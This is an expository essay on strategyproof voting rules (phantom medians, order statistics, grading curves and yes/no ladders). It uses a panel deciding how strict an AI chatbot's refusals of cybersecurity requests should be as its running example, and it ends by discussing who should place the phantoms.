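These rules are the order statistics. The k-th lowest ballot wins if k − 1 phantoms are at 1 and n − k are at 0. Each rule sets a majority requirement. With three phantoms at 1 and one at 0, the chatbot can be as permissive as 0.3 only if at least four of the five members report 0.3 or less. Only three do, so the outcome is the fourth-lowest ballot, 0.8.

Phantoms also solve the problem of an even number of voters. For four voters with peaks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, adding phantoms at 0, 0.25 and 1 makes the median 0.25. This equals the midpoint of the two middle ballots, but unlike the midpoint, it doesn't move if the 0.3 voter exaggerates by reporting a higher peak.

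Order statistics have the advantage over all other phantom rules that they don't depend on the units of the scale. Suppose someone relabels the strictness scale by squaring every value. The panel's ballots become 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.64 and 0.81, and their median is 0.09, which corresponds to 0.3 on the old scale. Phantoms at 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75 still give 0.5 on the new scale, but that corresponds to about 0.71 on the old one. The chatbot would become much stricter although nobody had changed their mind. Jennings and colleagues prove that, on a continuous scale, order statistics are the only anonymous and strategyproof rules with this property, apart from constant ones.

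Organisers who want other phantoms should therefore define them by behaviour, not by number. A phantom set at "refuses to develop exploits but still scans public systems" marks the same behaviour even if someone renumbers the scale.

### Giving some voters more power

Anonymity isn't always desirable. A regulator may have a legal duty that ordinary panel members lack, or one member may speak for a larger group than another. Moulin also described the strategyproof rules that treat voters differently. These rules replace the list of phantoms with one fixed ballot for each coalition (any set of voters, including the empty set).

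Write a(S) for the fixed ballot of coalition S. A larger coalition has at least as much power to lower the setting, so adding members to S never raises a(S). The formula, which *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) states for single-peaked preferences, is:

outcome = the minimum, over all coalitions S, of max(highest ballot in S, a(S))

For the empty coalition, which has no ballots, the term is just its fixed ballot.

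Massó and Moreno de Barreda offer an easier way to apply the rule. The setting starts at 0 and rises until it reaches a level where some coalition S has a fixed ballot, a(S), at or below that level and all its members reported that level or less. A coalition can therefore guarantee an outcome no higher than its fixed ballot if all its members report values no higher than that ballot. If every member of S reports 0 and everyone else reports 1, the outcome is a(S).

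Suppose a regulator joins the panel and has a limited veto over permissive settings. The rule could use these fixed ballots:

| Coalition | Fixed ballot |
|---|---|
| The regulator and at least three panel members | 0 |
| At least three panel members without the regulator | 0.6 |
| Any other coalition | 1 |

A panel majority can lower strictness to 0.6 on its own, but it needs the regulator's agreement to go lower. The panel's median is 0.3. If the regulator reports 0.5, the outcome is 0.5. If it reports 0.9, the outcome is 0.6, the most its veto can achieve. If it reports 0.2, the outcome is 0.3, because the veto doesn't let it make the chatbot more permissive than the panel wants. The regulator never gains by misstating its peak.

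The number in the middle row sets the veto's strength. Raising it to 1 would let the regulator impose any setting above the panel's median, and lowering it to 0 would remove the regulator's influence.

Weighted voting is another special case. Suppose the 0.8 and 0.9 members represent people outside the conversation whom a misused answer could harm, and each of them has two votes, making seven votes in total. A coalition with at least four votes gets a fixed ballot of 0, and every other coalition gets 1. As the setting rises from 0, the members who would accept it have three votes at 0.3 and five at 0.8. The outcome is 0.8 because that is the first setting accepted by members with at least four votes.

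The same formula also includes dictatorship, in which every coalition containing one particular voter has a fixed ballot of 0 and every other coalition has 1, so a strategyproof rule isn't necessarily fair. The number of fixed ballots could also become a burden, since thirty voters can form about a billion coalitions. In practice, a description as short as the table above can cover them all, and Jennings and colleagues show that any single vote requires only n + 1 of them.

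### A ladder of yes/no votes

A panel can apply a phantom-voter rule without seeing any phantoms. Gershkov and colleagues show that a series of yes/no votes can produce the same outcomes. They adapt a procedure common in European legislatures, which vote on the alternatives one at a time and stop at the first with enough support. In their version, the panel votes on the alternatives in order along the scale, and the number of yes votes required falls or stays the same at each step.

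This works well on the five-level strictness scale, where the chatbot refuses one more category of requests at each step. Suppose the panel members' favourite levels are 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. At each level they vote on whether to stop there or move up.

To match a given set of phantoms, the number of votes needed to stop at a level is n minus the number of phantoms at or below it. For phantoms at 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, the ladder looks like this:

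| Level | Phantoms at or below | Votes needed to stop | Members who want to stop | Votes needed to move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | none possible |

The panel moves past 0 and 0.25, then stops at 0.5, where three members want to stop and only two votes are needed. The median of the five favourite levels and the four phantoms is also 0.5. With two phantoms at each end of the scale, stopping would take three votes at every level below 1, and the panel would stop at 0.25, the median of the five favourite levels alone.

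The last column may be the easiest to explain to voters. One member can insist that the chatbot refuse to write ransomware, two can extend the refusal to exploits, four can extend it to scans, and only all five can extend it to repairing known flaws. Some American states already use rising thresholds like these for taxes. According to Gershkov and colleagues, the Nebraska legislature can raise property taxes in line with consumer prices by a simple majority. A larger increase, up to 5 per cent, needs a three-quarters majority, and anything beyond that needs a referendum.

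The number of votes needed to move up must never fall as the setting rises, or a member could gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose moving from 0.25 to 0.5 took four votes, but moving from 0.5 to 0.75 took only two. Five members have favourites at 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. If they vote honestly, four vote to leave 0.25 and two vote to leave 0.5, so the panel ends up at 0.75. A member who likes 0.5 best but prefers 0.25 to 0.75 would do better to vote against leaving 0.25. The move would then fail by one vote, and the setting would stay at 0.25.

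Even with hurdles in the right order, the ladder gives a slightly weaker guarantee than a single round of ballots. Honest voting is each member's best choice as long as the others vote consistently, meaning that anyone who votes to stop at one level also votes to stop at every higher level. If they don't, voting honestly can leave a member with a worse result. Suppose three members vote to stop at 0.25 but then vote to move on from 0.5, and a fourth always votes to move on. The fifth member's favourite is 0.5, so she honestly votes against stopping at 0.25. She then can't stop the panel at 0.5 on her own, and it ends up at 0.75. If she prefers 0.25 to 0.75, she would have done better by voting to stop at 0.25.

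This kind of inconsistent voting makes little sense for people with single-peaked preferences, so the problem may be rare. Gershkov and colleagues prove that honest voting remains an equilibrium even if the organisers publish every vote after each round. Organisers who want the full guarantee can ask each member once for their favourite level and work out all the yes/no votes from the answers.

With n voters and a scale of K levels, there are (n + K − 2)! / ((K − 1)! (n − 1)!) anonymous, efficient and strategyproof rules. With five voters and five levels, there are 70. When the 658 members of the German parliament chose among four proposals for the seat of government in 1991, they could have used any of 47,698,420 such rules. Strategyproofness alone gives no reason to prefer one of them, but Gershkov and colleagues look for the one with the highest expected welfare.

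### One curve for any number of voters

A list of phantoms works for only one size of electorate. If a sixth person joins the panel, the rule needs a fifth phantom, and somebody has to decide where it goes. If they already know who the sixth person is, they may be tempted to choose the spot that suits them.

The ladder suggests a remedy, which is to write the hurdles as shares of the electorate. In the example, strictness can reach 0.25 if one-fifth of the voters want at least that much. Going above 0.25, up to 0.5, takes two-fifths. Going above 0.5 takes four-fifths, and going above 0.75 takes everyone. Jennings and colleagues call such a schedule a grading curve. It assigns each setting y a share g(y), which never falls as y rises and is above zero for every y above 0. The outcome is the highest setting y for which the share of ballots at or above y is at least g(y). In symbols:

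outcome = sup { y : (number of ballots ≥ y) / n ≥ g(y) }

Here "sup" means the upper limit of the settings that pass the test. On the panel, two-fifths of the ballots are at or above 0.5, which is just enough for 0.5 to pass. A higher outcome would require four-fifths, so the outcome is 0.5, as before. A flat curve at one-half gives the plain median for any odd number of voters, and the straight line g(y) = y gives the uniform phantom rule.

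When a sixth voter joins, the same curve places the phantoms at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, so nobody has to decide again where to put them. The curve works equally well for a thousand voters or a million.

Using a single curve also makes the rule consistent. If two groups separately reach the same outcome, they will reach it again when they pool their ballots. Jennings and colleagues prove that the anonymous, strategyproof rules with this property are exactly those that use the same grading curve for every size of electorate. Always taking the second-highest ballot is not consistent. Two panels identical to the example would each choose 0.8, but together they would choose 0.9, because the pooled ballots would include two at 0.9. Raising the setting would take only two voters in ten, instead of two in five.

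A related property is participation: nobody gets a worse outcome by voting than by abstaining. Suppose a panel's bylaws prescribe the plain median for five voters but the second-highest ballot for six or more. A sixth member who wants 0.1 could raise the outcome from 0.3 to 0.8 by voting, so she would do better to abstain, even though the rule is strategyproof for each fixed number of voters.

With a single curve under which every setting can win, voting can't give a voter a worse outcome than staying home. For example, a ballot of 0.1 never increases the share of voters who want any setting above 0.1, so it can't raise the outcome from 0.3. More generally, Jennings and colleagues prove that a strategyproof rule has this property, called participation, if it is consistent and can produce every setting. Nobody knows the turnout of a public vote on an AI policy in advance, so publishing a curve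 is safer than publishing a list of phantoms. A curve does not protect the vote against people who cast several ballots under false names.

### Coalitions and very large electorates

So far we have considered only voters who lie on their own, but advocacy groups and companies can coordinate many ballots. Under phantom rules, no group can misreport together and get an outcome that all its members like better than the one honest votes would produce.

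Suppose honest reports give an outcome of x, and a group tries to raise it. The median can rise only if someone whose peak is at or below x reports more than x. A higher outcome is worse for her, so she has no reason to take part. The same applies to a group that wants to lower the outcome. On the panel with phantoms at 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, the setting stays at 0.5 even if the three permissive members all report 0.

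According to Weymark, no group of voters can game any of the rules in Moulin's theorems. For a fixed number of voters with single-peaked preferences, a rule that no individual can game is also safe against groups.

This is no longer true in a very large electorate. Hellwig (2021), in *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences*, models a population in which each voter is too small to affect the result. In that model, every anonymous rule is strategyproof for individuals, because a lie changes nothing. This includes the mean, and even a rule that makes the chatbot more permissive when everyone wants it stricter.

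Individual strategyproofness is therefore too weak a test for a vote among millions of users. The mean passes it in Hellwig's model, but a campaign could still exploit it. If 30 per cent of voters want 0.8 and an organisation persuades them all to report 1 instead, the mean rises by 0.06. These voters all gain, although none of them would have had much reason to exaggerate alone.

Hellwig identifies which anonymous rules remain safe when any group can coordinate. Apart from some details about exact ties, they are series of yes/no votes between neighbouring settings, where the share needed to move up never falls as the setting rises. He interprets them as Moulin's phantom rules for a large population. The same family of rules remains on a panel of five, but there the threat of a single dishonest member is enough to rule out all other rules, while in an electorate of millions only the threat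 of organised groups does so.

How much this matters depends on whether groups can organise. Hellwig deliberately ignores the difficulties of organising and assumes that groups know everything about the other voters. A scattered public with no campaigns might answer an averaging survey fairly honestly, but it would be risky to assume this of an AI company's users, who can easily find one another online.

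### Voters who care only about distance

The rules in Moulin's theorem are strategyproof for every kind of single-peaked preference, including that of a person with a peak of 0.3 who would rather have 0.6 than 0.2. If the organisers could be sure that all voters prefer whichever outcome is closer to their peak, they could choose from more rules. Massó and Moreno de Barreda describe all the strategyproof rules for such symmetric preferences. The additional ones are phantom rules, or their coalition versions, with jumps.

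Suppose a company's model can deliver any strictness up to 0.2 or from 0.6 upward, but nothing in between. The rule could take the plain median and, if it fell in the gap, move it to the nearer end. The panel's median of 0.3 would become 0.2. The voter at 0.3 has no reason to object if she cares only about distance, since 0.2 is closer to her peak than 0.6. Massó and Moreno de Barreda show that such rules are strategyproof as long as no fixed ballot lies inside the gap and the rule handles ties at the midpoint suitably.

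But if the 0.3 voter worries more about misuse than about needless refusals, she may prefer 0.6 to 0.2. She can then report 0.5, which moves the median to 0.5 and the final setting to 0.6. Symmetry is a strong assumption for strictness, because a chatbot that is too permissive does a different kind of harm from one that is too strict.

If the organisers know about the gap before the vote, they can avoid the assumption by listing only the available settings and asking each voter for her favourite. The 0.3 voter would then choose between 0.2 and 0.6 herself, instead of leaving the choice to a rounding rule. Weymark proves Moulin's theorem for any set of two or more points on a line, with or without gaps.

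## Where to put the phantoms

Every placement of the phantoms gives a strategyproof rule, so organisers must choose a placement on other grounds. As in the six test votes, the k-th lowest phantom is the outcome when k voters report 1 and the rest report 0. Placing the phantoms therefore means deciding in advance what compromise each such split should produce.

### At the ends of the scale

Placing two phantoms at 0 and two at 1 gives the plain median, which is 0.3 for the panel. This rule allows no compromise, and whichever side has three votes gets its extreme.

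The median beats every alternative in a majority vote and also has the smallest total distance from the voters' peaks. On the panel the total is 1.4. Raising the setting from 0.3 to 0.4 would bring it closer to two members but take it further from three, and the total would rise to 1.5. With an odd number of voters, no other rule always matches the median's total, whether or not it is strategyproof. Organisers who think that a voter's loss is proportional to distance, and that everyone's losses count equally, have no reason to choose another rule.

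The median works poorly when a large minority disagrees. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues give an example in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* in which 100 voters want to spend a whole budget on one project and 99 want to spend it on another. The median gives everything to the project with 100 supporters. If one of those supporters changed sides, that project would get nothing.

When the number of voters is even, splitting the phantoms equally between the two ends leaves one over. Freeman and colleagues put it at 0.5, which treats both directions alike. The outcome is then the point between the two middle ballots closest to 0.5.

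*Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) gives a reason to use a spare phantom instead of always taking the lower (or the upper) middle ballot. If the ballots are a random sample from a population whose peaks are spread symmetrically around some centre, the outcome with a spare phantom estimates that centre at least as well as either middle ballot, wherever the organisers put the phantom. When the phantom is below the centre, any outcome that differs from the lower middle ballot is higher than that ballot but no higher than the phantom, so it is closer to the centre. A phantom above the centre improves on the upper middle ballot in the same way, and the two middle ballots are equally accurate by symmetry.

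Placing unequal numbers of phantoms at 0 and 1 creates a supermajority requirement. In the earlier example, one phantom at 0 and three at 1 gave the panel 0.8. Loosening the threshold then takes four members, while tightening it takes only two. Three phantoms at 0 and one at 1 would give 0.2. Organisers might want a supermajority rule if they think mistakes in one direction are worse than in the other.

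A supermajority of this kind doesn't protect the current setting. If the chatbot is now at 0.3, a rule that requires four votes for loosening will still raise it to 0.8, even though three of the five members want 0.3 or less. To make any change difficult, the organisers have to put phantoms at the current setting.

### At the status quo

Suppose the current strictness is 0.5 and the organisers want it to change only if four of the five members agree on the direction. They can put two phantoms at 0.5 and one at each end. Three members want less than 0.5 and two want more, so the setting stays at 0.5. Many countries protect their constitutions in a similar way. Gershkov and colleagues note that Germany and Austria require a two-thirds majority in parliament for an amendment.

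Putting all four phantoms at 0.5 goes further and requires unanimity. For a status quo of p, the formula is:

outcome = median of (lowest ballot, p, highest ballot)

The outcome is p unless every ballot lies on the same side of p, in which case the outcome is the ballot nearest to it. The panel's outcome is 0.5. If the status quo were 0.05, all five members would want a stricter chatbot, and the outcome would move to 0.1, the smallest change any member asked for.

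This may suit a small board whose members each represent a party that must consent. It makes little sense for a public vote, because a thousand voters will almost always include someone on each side of the status quo, and the threshold will almost never change.

Interior phantoms can also protect individuals without giving them a veto. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2021) studies a guarantee that the outcome is at most 1 − 1/n from every voter's peak (0.8 for five voters). A phantom median rule provides this guarantee exactly when every phantom lies between 1/n and 1 − 1/n.

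The rule that Aziz and colleagues call the constrained median has the best worst-case welfare of these rules. It puts half the phantoms at each end of that range. For the panel, the phantoms are at 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and the outcome is still 0.3. The rule differs from the median only near the ends of the scale. If three members wanted 0 and two wanted 1, it would give 0.2 instead of 0. The protection is weak in a large electorate. With a thousand voters, the rule only guarantees each of them an outcome within 0.999 of their peak.

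### Evenly spaced

The uniform phantom rule, which here places phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, gives the panel 0.4. Its outcome is the highest setting y for which at least a share y of the voters report y or more. Two of the five members, or 40 per cent, report at least 0.4, and any higher setting would need more than 40 per cent to report at least that much.

The rule is *proportional*, which means if everyone votes 0 or 1, the outcome equals the share who voted 1. If 40 per cent vote 1 and the rest vote 0, the setting is 0.4. In the budget example, the project with 100 supporters would get 100/199 of the money, just over half.

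No other strategyproof rule has this property, under mild conditions. Freeman and colleagues give a short proof for rules that treat voters alike and respond continuously to their ballots. With k voters at 1 and the others at 0, the outcome is the k-th phantom, and proportionality requires it to be k/n, which fixes the position of every phantom. Aziz and colleagues show that the proof doesn't need to assume equal treatment of voters, as long as the outcome matches the vote whenever voters are unanimous. Jennings and colleagues need neither condition, because they require the rule to be strategyproof for every single-peaked preference, not just for voters who care only about the outcome's distance from their preferred point.

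Proportionality applies only when every voter's peak is at one end or the other, which must be rare in practice. Aziz and colleagues therefore add guarantees for groups. If s of the n voters share a peak, the outcome should be no further than 1 − s/n from it. If their peaks are spread over a range r, the outcome should be no further than 1 − s/n + r from any of those peaks. The uniform rule satisfies both conditions, and it is the only strategyproof rule that satisfies either.

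If three members of a panel want 0.2 and two want 0.9, the two are entitled to an outcome within 0.6 of their peak. The median gives 0.2, which is 0.7 away from their peak, but the uniform rule gives 0.4, which is 0.5 away.

The uniform rule's proportionality leaves the majority worse off. Aziz and colleagues measure each voter's welfare as 1 minus the distance from the outcome to the voter's peak. In the worst case for a large electorate, the highest possible total welfare is about 21 per cent higher than the total under the uniform rule. This case arises when roughly 29 per cent of voters are at one end and everyone else is at the other. No proportional rule has a better worst case, even among rules that voters can game.

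The name can also mislead when the ballots are close together. If three members want 0 and two want 0.2, the uniform rule gives 0.2, so the minority gets everything it wants. Dividing the distance between the two groups in proportion to their size would give 0.08. Aziz and colleagues show that no strategyproof rule can guarantee this stricter proportionality, which measures distances against the range of the actual ballots. If the scale ended at 0.2, evenly spaced phantoms would give 0.08. Organisers who plan to use the uniform rule should therefore leave out extreme settings that nobody is likely to want, because these affect the result even if they get no votes.

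### Where exaggeration leads

With honest ballots, the uniform rule gives the panel 0.40, the same result the average reaches once everyone has finished exaggerating. Aziz and colleagues prove that these two results always match, and they credit Renault and Trannoy with an earlier proof in a slightly different setting.

To see why, suppose the average has settled at y. A voter with a peak above y would raise her ballot if she could, so it must already be at 1. By the same reasoning, the ballot of every voter with a peak below y must be at 0. If nobody's peak is exactly y, the average is the share of voters whose peaks are above y, which is also the uniform rule's outcome.

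A voter whose peak is at y reports whatever number keeps the average at y. With peaks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.45, 0.8 and 0.9, the middle voter can get 0.45 by reporting 0.25 when the two voters below her report 0 and the two above her report 1. The uniform rule also gives 0.45, but she only has to report her peak.

The theorem holds for the average and for any other rule that responds continuously to the ballots, rises whenever a ballot rises, and gives groups with a shared peak the guarantee described above. If voters are strategic and well informed, all such rules lead to the uniform outcome.

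This weakens the case for the average as a way of giving minorities some influence. Organisers can get the same result from the uniform rule, and the ballots will still record what people want. The uniform rule also avoids penalising honest voters. If only the 0.8 and 0.9 voters exaggerate, the average rises to 0.52, while the uniform rule still gives 0.4. Real voters might never reach the equilibrium, because it requires everyone to work out how to respond to everyone else.

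### Close to the mean

Some organisers may want the average of the honest peaks, which is 0.46 on the panel. No strategyproof rule can always produce it, but Caragiannis and colleagues worked out how close one can get without knowing anything about the electorate. They again treat the ballots as a random sample, this time from any population with peaks between 0 and 1. They measure the squared distance between the outcome and the population's mean as the sample grows, and take the worst case over all populations. This error is 1/4 for the median and 1/16 for evenly spaced phantoms, and no strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and stays within the range of the ballots can do better than 1/16.

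The median does worst when half the population wants 0 and half wants 1. The mean is 0.5, but the median is at one end of the scale, so it misses the mean by 0.5 and the squared error is 1/4. The uniform rule chooses exactly 0.5 for this population, so its error is zero.

The uniform rule does worst when half the population wants 0 and half wants 0.5. Half the voters report at least 0.5, so the outcome is 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so the error is 0.25 and the squared error is 1/16. Four voters with peaks at 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 are enough to produce this error.

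The general formula uses G(x), the share of phantoms at or below x:

largest error = the maximum, over all x, of x(1 − G(x)) and (1 − x)G(x)

Strictly, the worst error is the upper limit of these values, since the median approaches its worst error without reaching it. With evenly spaced phantoms, G(x) = x, so both terms become x(1 − x), which is at most 0.25. For the median, half the phantoms are at 0, so x(1 − G(x)) is x/2, which approaches 0.5 near the top of the scale.

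No placement of the phantoms can guarantee an error below 0.25. Suppose half the voters report 0 and half report 1, and call the outcome z. If z is at least 0.5, the voters at 1 can all move down to z without changing the outcome, because a ballot above the outcome doesn't affect it as long as it stays at or above it. Half the ballots are then at 0 and half at z, so the mean is z/2 and the outcome exceeds it by z/2, which is at least 0.25. If z is below 0.5, moving the voters at 0 up to z leaves the outcome more than 0.25 below the mean.

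Even spacing is one of many placements that achieve the optimum. Under the formula, half the phantoms must be at or below 0.5, but the share at or below 0.25 can be anything from zero to a third. Of these placements, only even spacing also gives the exact mean for every large population that votes only 0 or 1.

The guarantee doesn't depend on a large sample either. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2022) proves that the uniform rule's outcome is within 0.25 of the ballots' mean for any number of voters. On the panel, the uniform rule's outcome is 0.06 from the mean, and the median is 0.16 from it.

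The uniform rule has a good worst case, but it isn't better for every electorate. Caragiannis and colleagues compared the two rules on bell-shaped populations cut off at 0 and 1. The uniform rule was closer to the mean for most combinations of centre and spread, but its advantage depended mainly on a wide spread. If nearly everyone wants about 0.1, the uniform rule picks a ballot that only about a tenth of voters exceed, while the median picks one from the middle of the cluster. Organisers who expect broad agreement near one end of the scale should prefer the median.

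### From the ends to the middle

Jennings and colleagues found a formula that connects the median, the uniform rule and the rule with every phantom at 0.5. In this formula, each voter's loss is the distance from their peak to the outcome, raised to a power q. The higher q is, the more one large distance counts relative to several small ones.

If k voters are at 1 and n − k are at 0, the outcome y with the smallest total loss satisfies k(1 − y)^(q−1) = (n − k)y^(q−1) for any q above 1. Solving for y gives the position of the k-th phantom:

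k-th phantom = 1 / (1 + ((n − k)/k)^(1/(q−1)))

These phantoms minimise the largest total loss that any set of ballots could produce. They also minimise the expected total loss if every voter's peak is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. For the panel they give:

| Power q | Phantoms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.06, 0.31, 0.69, 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 |
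| 3 | 0.33, 0.45, 0.55, 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Very large | all close to 0.5 | 0.5 |

The more the organisers worry about leaving anyone far from the outcome, the closer to the middle they should put the phantoms. They can't work out the right power from the ballots, because a voter's peak shows what she wants but not how quickly her losses grow as the outcome moves away from it.

### Using what the organisers expect

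Organisers may know something about the voters in advance, perhaps from a survey. Gershkov and colleagues show how to use this information to set the hurdles in the ladder of yes/no votes so that they maximise expected welfare.

Assume that each voter's peak is an independent draw from a known distribution and that losses grow with the square of distance. A voter whose peak is midway between two neighbouring levels is indifferent between them. Call that midpoint c. Let A be the average peak of people above c, and B the average peak of people below it. The share of votes needed to stop at the lower level is:

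share needed to stop = (A − c) / (A − B)

Multiplying the required share by n and rounding up gives the number of votes needed. A hurdle affects the result only when the count is right at it. At that point, the organisers know how many voters are on each side of c, and they can use A and B to estimate the average peak. With squared losses, the best level is the one closest to that average. The formula sets the hurdle where the estimated average is c, so that the two levels are equally good. The formula works as long as the required share falls from each level to the next, which it does for many common distributions.

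On the five-level strictness scale, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If peaks are equally likely anywhere, A is (1 + c)/2 and B is c/2, so the required share is 1 − c. A group of five therefore needs 5, 4, 2 and 1 votes to stop at the first four levels, respectively. These are the hurdles from the earlier ladder example, in which members with favourite levels of 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 stopped at 0.5. The matching phantoms are the evenly spaced ones, each moved to the nearest available level.

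Now suppose a survey suggests that permissive views are more common, with the density of peaks falling in a straight line from its highest value at 0 to zero at 1. The required shares become about 82, 51, 26 and 7 per cent, or 5, 3, 2 and 1 votes. One phantom moves from 0.5 to 0.25, and the same panel stops at 0.25. People who want more than 0.375 are now likely to want only a little more, so they gain less from a stricter setting, and fewer votes are needed to stop. The setting is half as strict because the organisers' expectations changed, although every ballot is the same, and a biased or outdated survey could have the same effect.

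Gershkov and colleagues also give an example in which all the phantoms belong on the middle of three ordered options. Each voter gets a small benefit from her favourite, nothing from her second choice and a large loss from her last. With single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle option last. If some voters prefer the lowest option and others the highest, only the middle one avoids a large loss.

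The best rule requires unanimity to stop at the lowest option and a single vote to stop at the middle one. This puts every phantom on the middle option, so an extreme wins only if everyone wants it. Any rule that requires the same share of votes at every step, such as a simple majority, will sometimes choose an extreme that is a disaster for part of the group. If a very permissive chatbot and a very strict one would each be intolerable to some of the people affected, this is a good argument for putting the phantoms on a moderate setting.

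### When opinions move together

In a large electorate with independent peaks, the organisers hardly need interior phantoms to maximise welfare. They can predict the distribution of ballots almost exactly, so they know roughly what share of voters will be below the mean. A rule that uses this share as the hurdle at every level will pick a setting close to the mean. Gershkov and colleagues apply this to decisions where richer people want higher settings. With income inequality in the range typical of Western democracies, the best single hurdle is between 58 and 68 per cent.

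A single hurdle no longer works if events can shift everyone's views together. In a quiet year, for example, voters' peaks might follow the permissive distribution from the survey, with a mean of 0.33 and 56 per cent of voters below it. After a serious misuse incident, the distribution might reverse, with a mean of 0.67 and 44 per cent of voters below it. The organisers have to set the rule before they know which kind of year it will be.

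A hurdle of 56 per cent at every level gives the right answer in the quiet year, but after an incident it gives 0.75 instead of 0.67. The organisers can get both cases right by requiring 56 per cent to stop at 0.33 and only 44 per cent to stop at 0.67. Adding voters doesn't solve this, because a larger sample doesn't help the organisers predict whether an incident will happen.

The alternative is to change the hurdle when circumstances change. In Missouri, tax increases above $70 million normally require a referendum, but the legislature can pass them by a two-thirds majority if the governor declares an emergency. Someone must then decide what counts as an emergency. Hurdles that vary along the scale adjust without such a decision, because the ballots show how far opinion has moved.

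### The price of interior phantoms

Phantoms between the ends of the scale, including those in the uniform rule, make the result depend on the scale's units. Suppose the organisers square every value on the strictness scale. The uniform rule still returns 0.4, but that is now equivalent to about 0.63 on the old scale, while the median stays equivalent to 0.3.

Jennings and colleagues proved that order statistics are the only phantom median rules that give the same result under every relabelling of a continuous scale. A phantom fixed at 0.4 doesn't move with the ballots when the scale is relabelled, so some relabelling will change the result.

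Defining the phantoms by behaviour protects the rule against later relabelling, but the organisers still have to choose the behaviours. Phantoms at the status quo avoid this problem because the chatbot's current behaviour is the same whatever number it has. Evenly spaced phantoms can't be placed until someone decides how far apart the behaviours are. On the strictness scale, the step from refusing ransomware to refusing exploits and the step from refusing scans to refusing repairs are both 0.25 only because someone spaced the scale's five levels equally.

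Even a scale with familiar units may not settle where to put the phantoms. Suppose a company may release a model only if the yearly probability of some harm is at or below a limit, and five people vote on that limit, on a scale from one in a million to one in a hundred. Three choose the lowest value and two choose the highest. If the phantoms are evenly spaced in probability, the limit is about one in 250. If they are evenly spaced in factors of ten, it is about one in 25,000. Each limit is proportional on its own scale, but the first permits a hundred times as much risk as the second. The median is one in a million on either scale.

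The uniform rule therefore suits settings whose unit has a meaning of its own, such as the share of a computing budget to spend on safety testing. For most strictness scales, an order statistic or phantoms placed at a specific behaviour are easier to defend. The welfare-maximising hurdles don't depend on how the organisers number the levels, but they depend on assumptions about how voters' losses grow and how their peaks are distributed, and those assumptions may be even harder to justify.

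The table compares the placements on the panel, with a status quo of 0.5. The last two rows use the five-level scale and the members' favourite levels.

| Placement | Phantoms | Outcome | Main reason to use it | What it depends on besides the ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.3 | Majority support and least total distance | Nothing |
| More at the top | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | Loosening takes four of five votes | The size of the supermajority |
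| More at the bottom | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | Tightening takes four of five votes | The size of the supermajority |
| Half at the status quo | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | Any change takes four of five votes | The status quo and the size of the supermajority |
| All at the status quo | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | Any change takes unanimity | The status quo |
| Constrained median | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.3 | Some protection for each voter | The units |
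| Evenly spaced | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 | Proportionality and the best worst-case distance from the mean | The units |
| Welfare optimum, peaks equally likely anywhere | 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5 | Highest expected welfare | Assumed losses and distribution of peaks |
| Welfare optimum, permissive peaks more likely | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.25 | Highest expected welfare | Assumed losses and distribution of peaks |

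## Who decides where the phantoms go

The phantom setter, the person or body that places the phantoms, can have far more influence than any voter. Suppose the setter wants the panel's strictness to be 0.7 and puts all four phantoms there. The nine ballots in order are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the median, the fifth ballot, is 0.7. She can get any other value from 0.1 to 0.9 in the same way, even though every voter is honest.

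The voter who places the phantoms in effect has four votes on a panel where everyone else has one. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because it limits what voters can gain by misreporting under a given rule, and she gains by choosing the rule.

The setter needs to know little about the voters to get 0.7. She can put every phantom there, and the outcome will be 0.7 as long as at least one person wants less and at least one wants more, which is almost certain in a large public vote. Four phantoms in one place may look suspicious, but with better information she can hide her aim. Suppose she knows that three members want less than 0.5, the highest of them 0.3, and that two want more than 0.5. She can then get 0.5 with phantoms at 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which look almost evenly spaced, though exactly even spacing would give 0.4. This is riskier, because if the middle voter turned out to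 want 0.6 instead of 0.3, the outcome would be 0.6.

Her power also depends on how much the voters disagree, because the outcome always falls within the range of the real ballots. If all five peaks lay between 0.28 and 0.32, her placement of the phantoms could change the outcome by at most 0.04.

### Placing the phantoms before the vote

The setter has to place the phantoms before she sees any ballots. If she waits, she can put them all at the mean of the ballots, which makes the mean the outcome, and voters can again gain by exaggerating. In the same way, she could disguise as a phantom rule any other formula that picks a value between the lowest and highest ballots.

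A survey before the vote can cause the same problem if the setter uses it to place the phantoms, as with the welfare-maximising hurdles. People who want a permissive chatbot could exaggerate in the survey and then vote honestly. Surveying people who won't vote doesn't help if they will have to live with the result. Data gathered earlier for another purpose are safer but may be out of date.

### The developer or a regulator

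The company that makes the chatbot is the obvious candidate to place the phantoms. Its engineers know which settings the model can deliver, and they can react quickly when a new version changes what the scale means. But the company has commercial reasons to prefer some settings, and its records of what users ask and complain about help it guess how people will vote. Many people would also distrust the result. Only 15 per cent of Americans trust AI companies to manage what they build, according to a report by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) on Anthropic's survey of 51,993 people.

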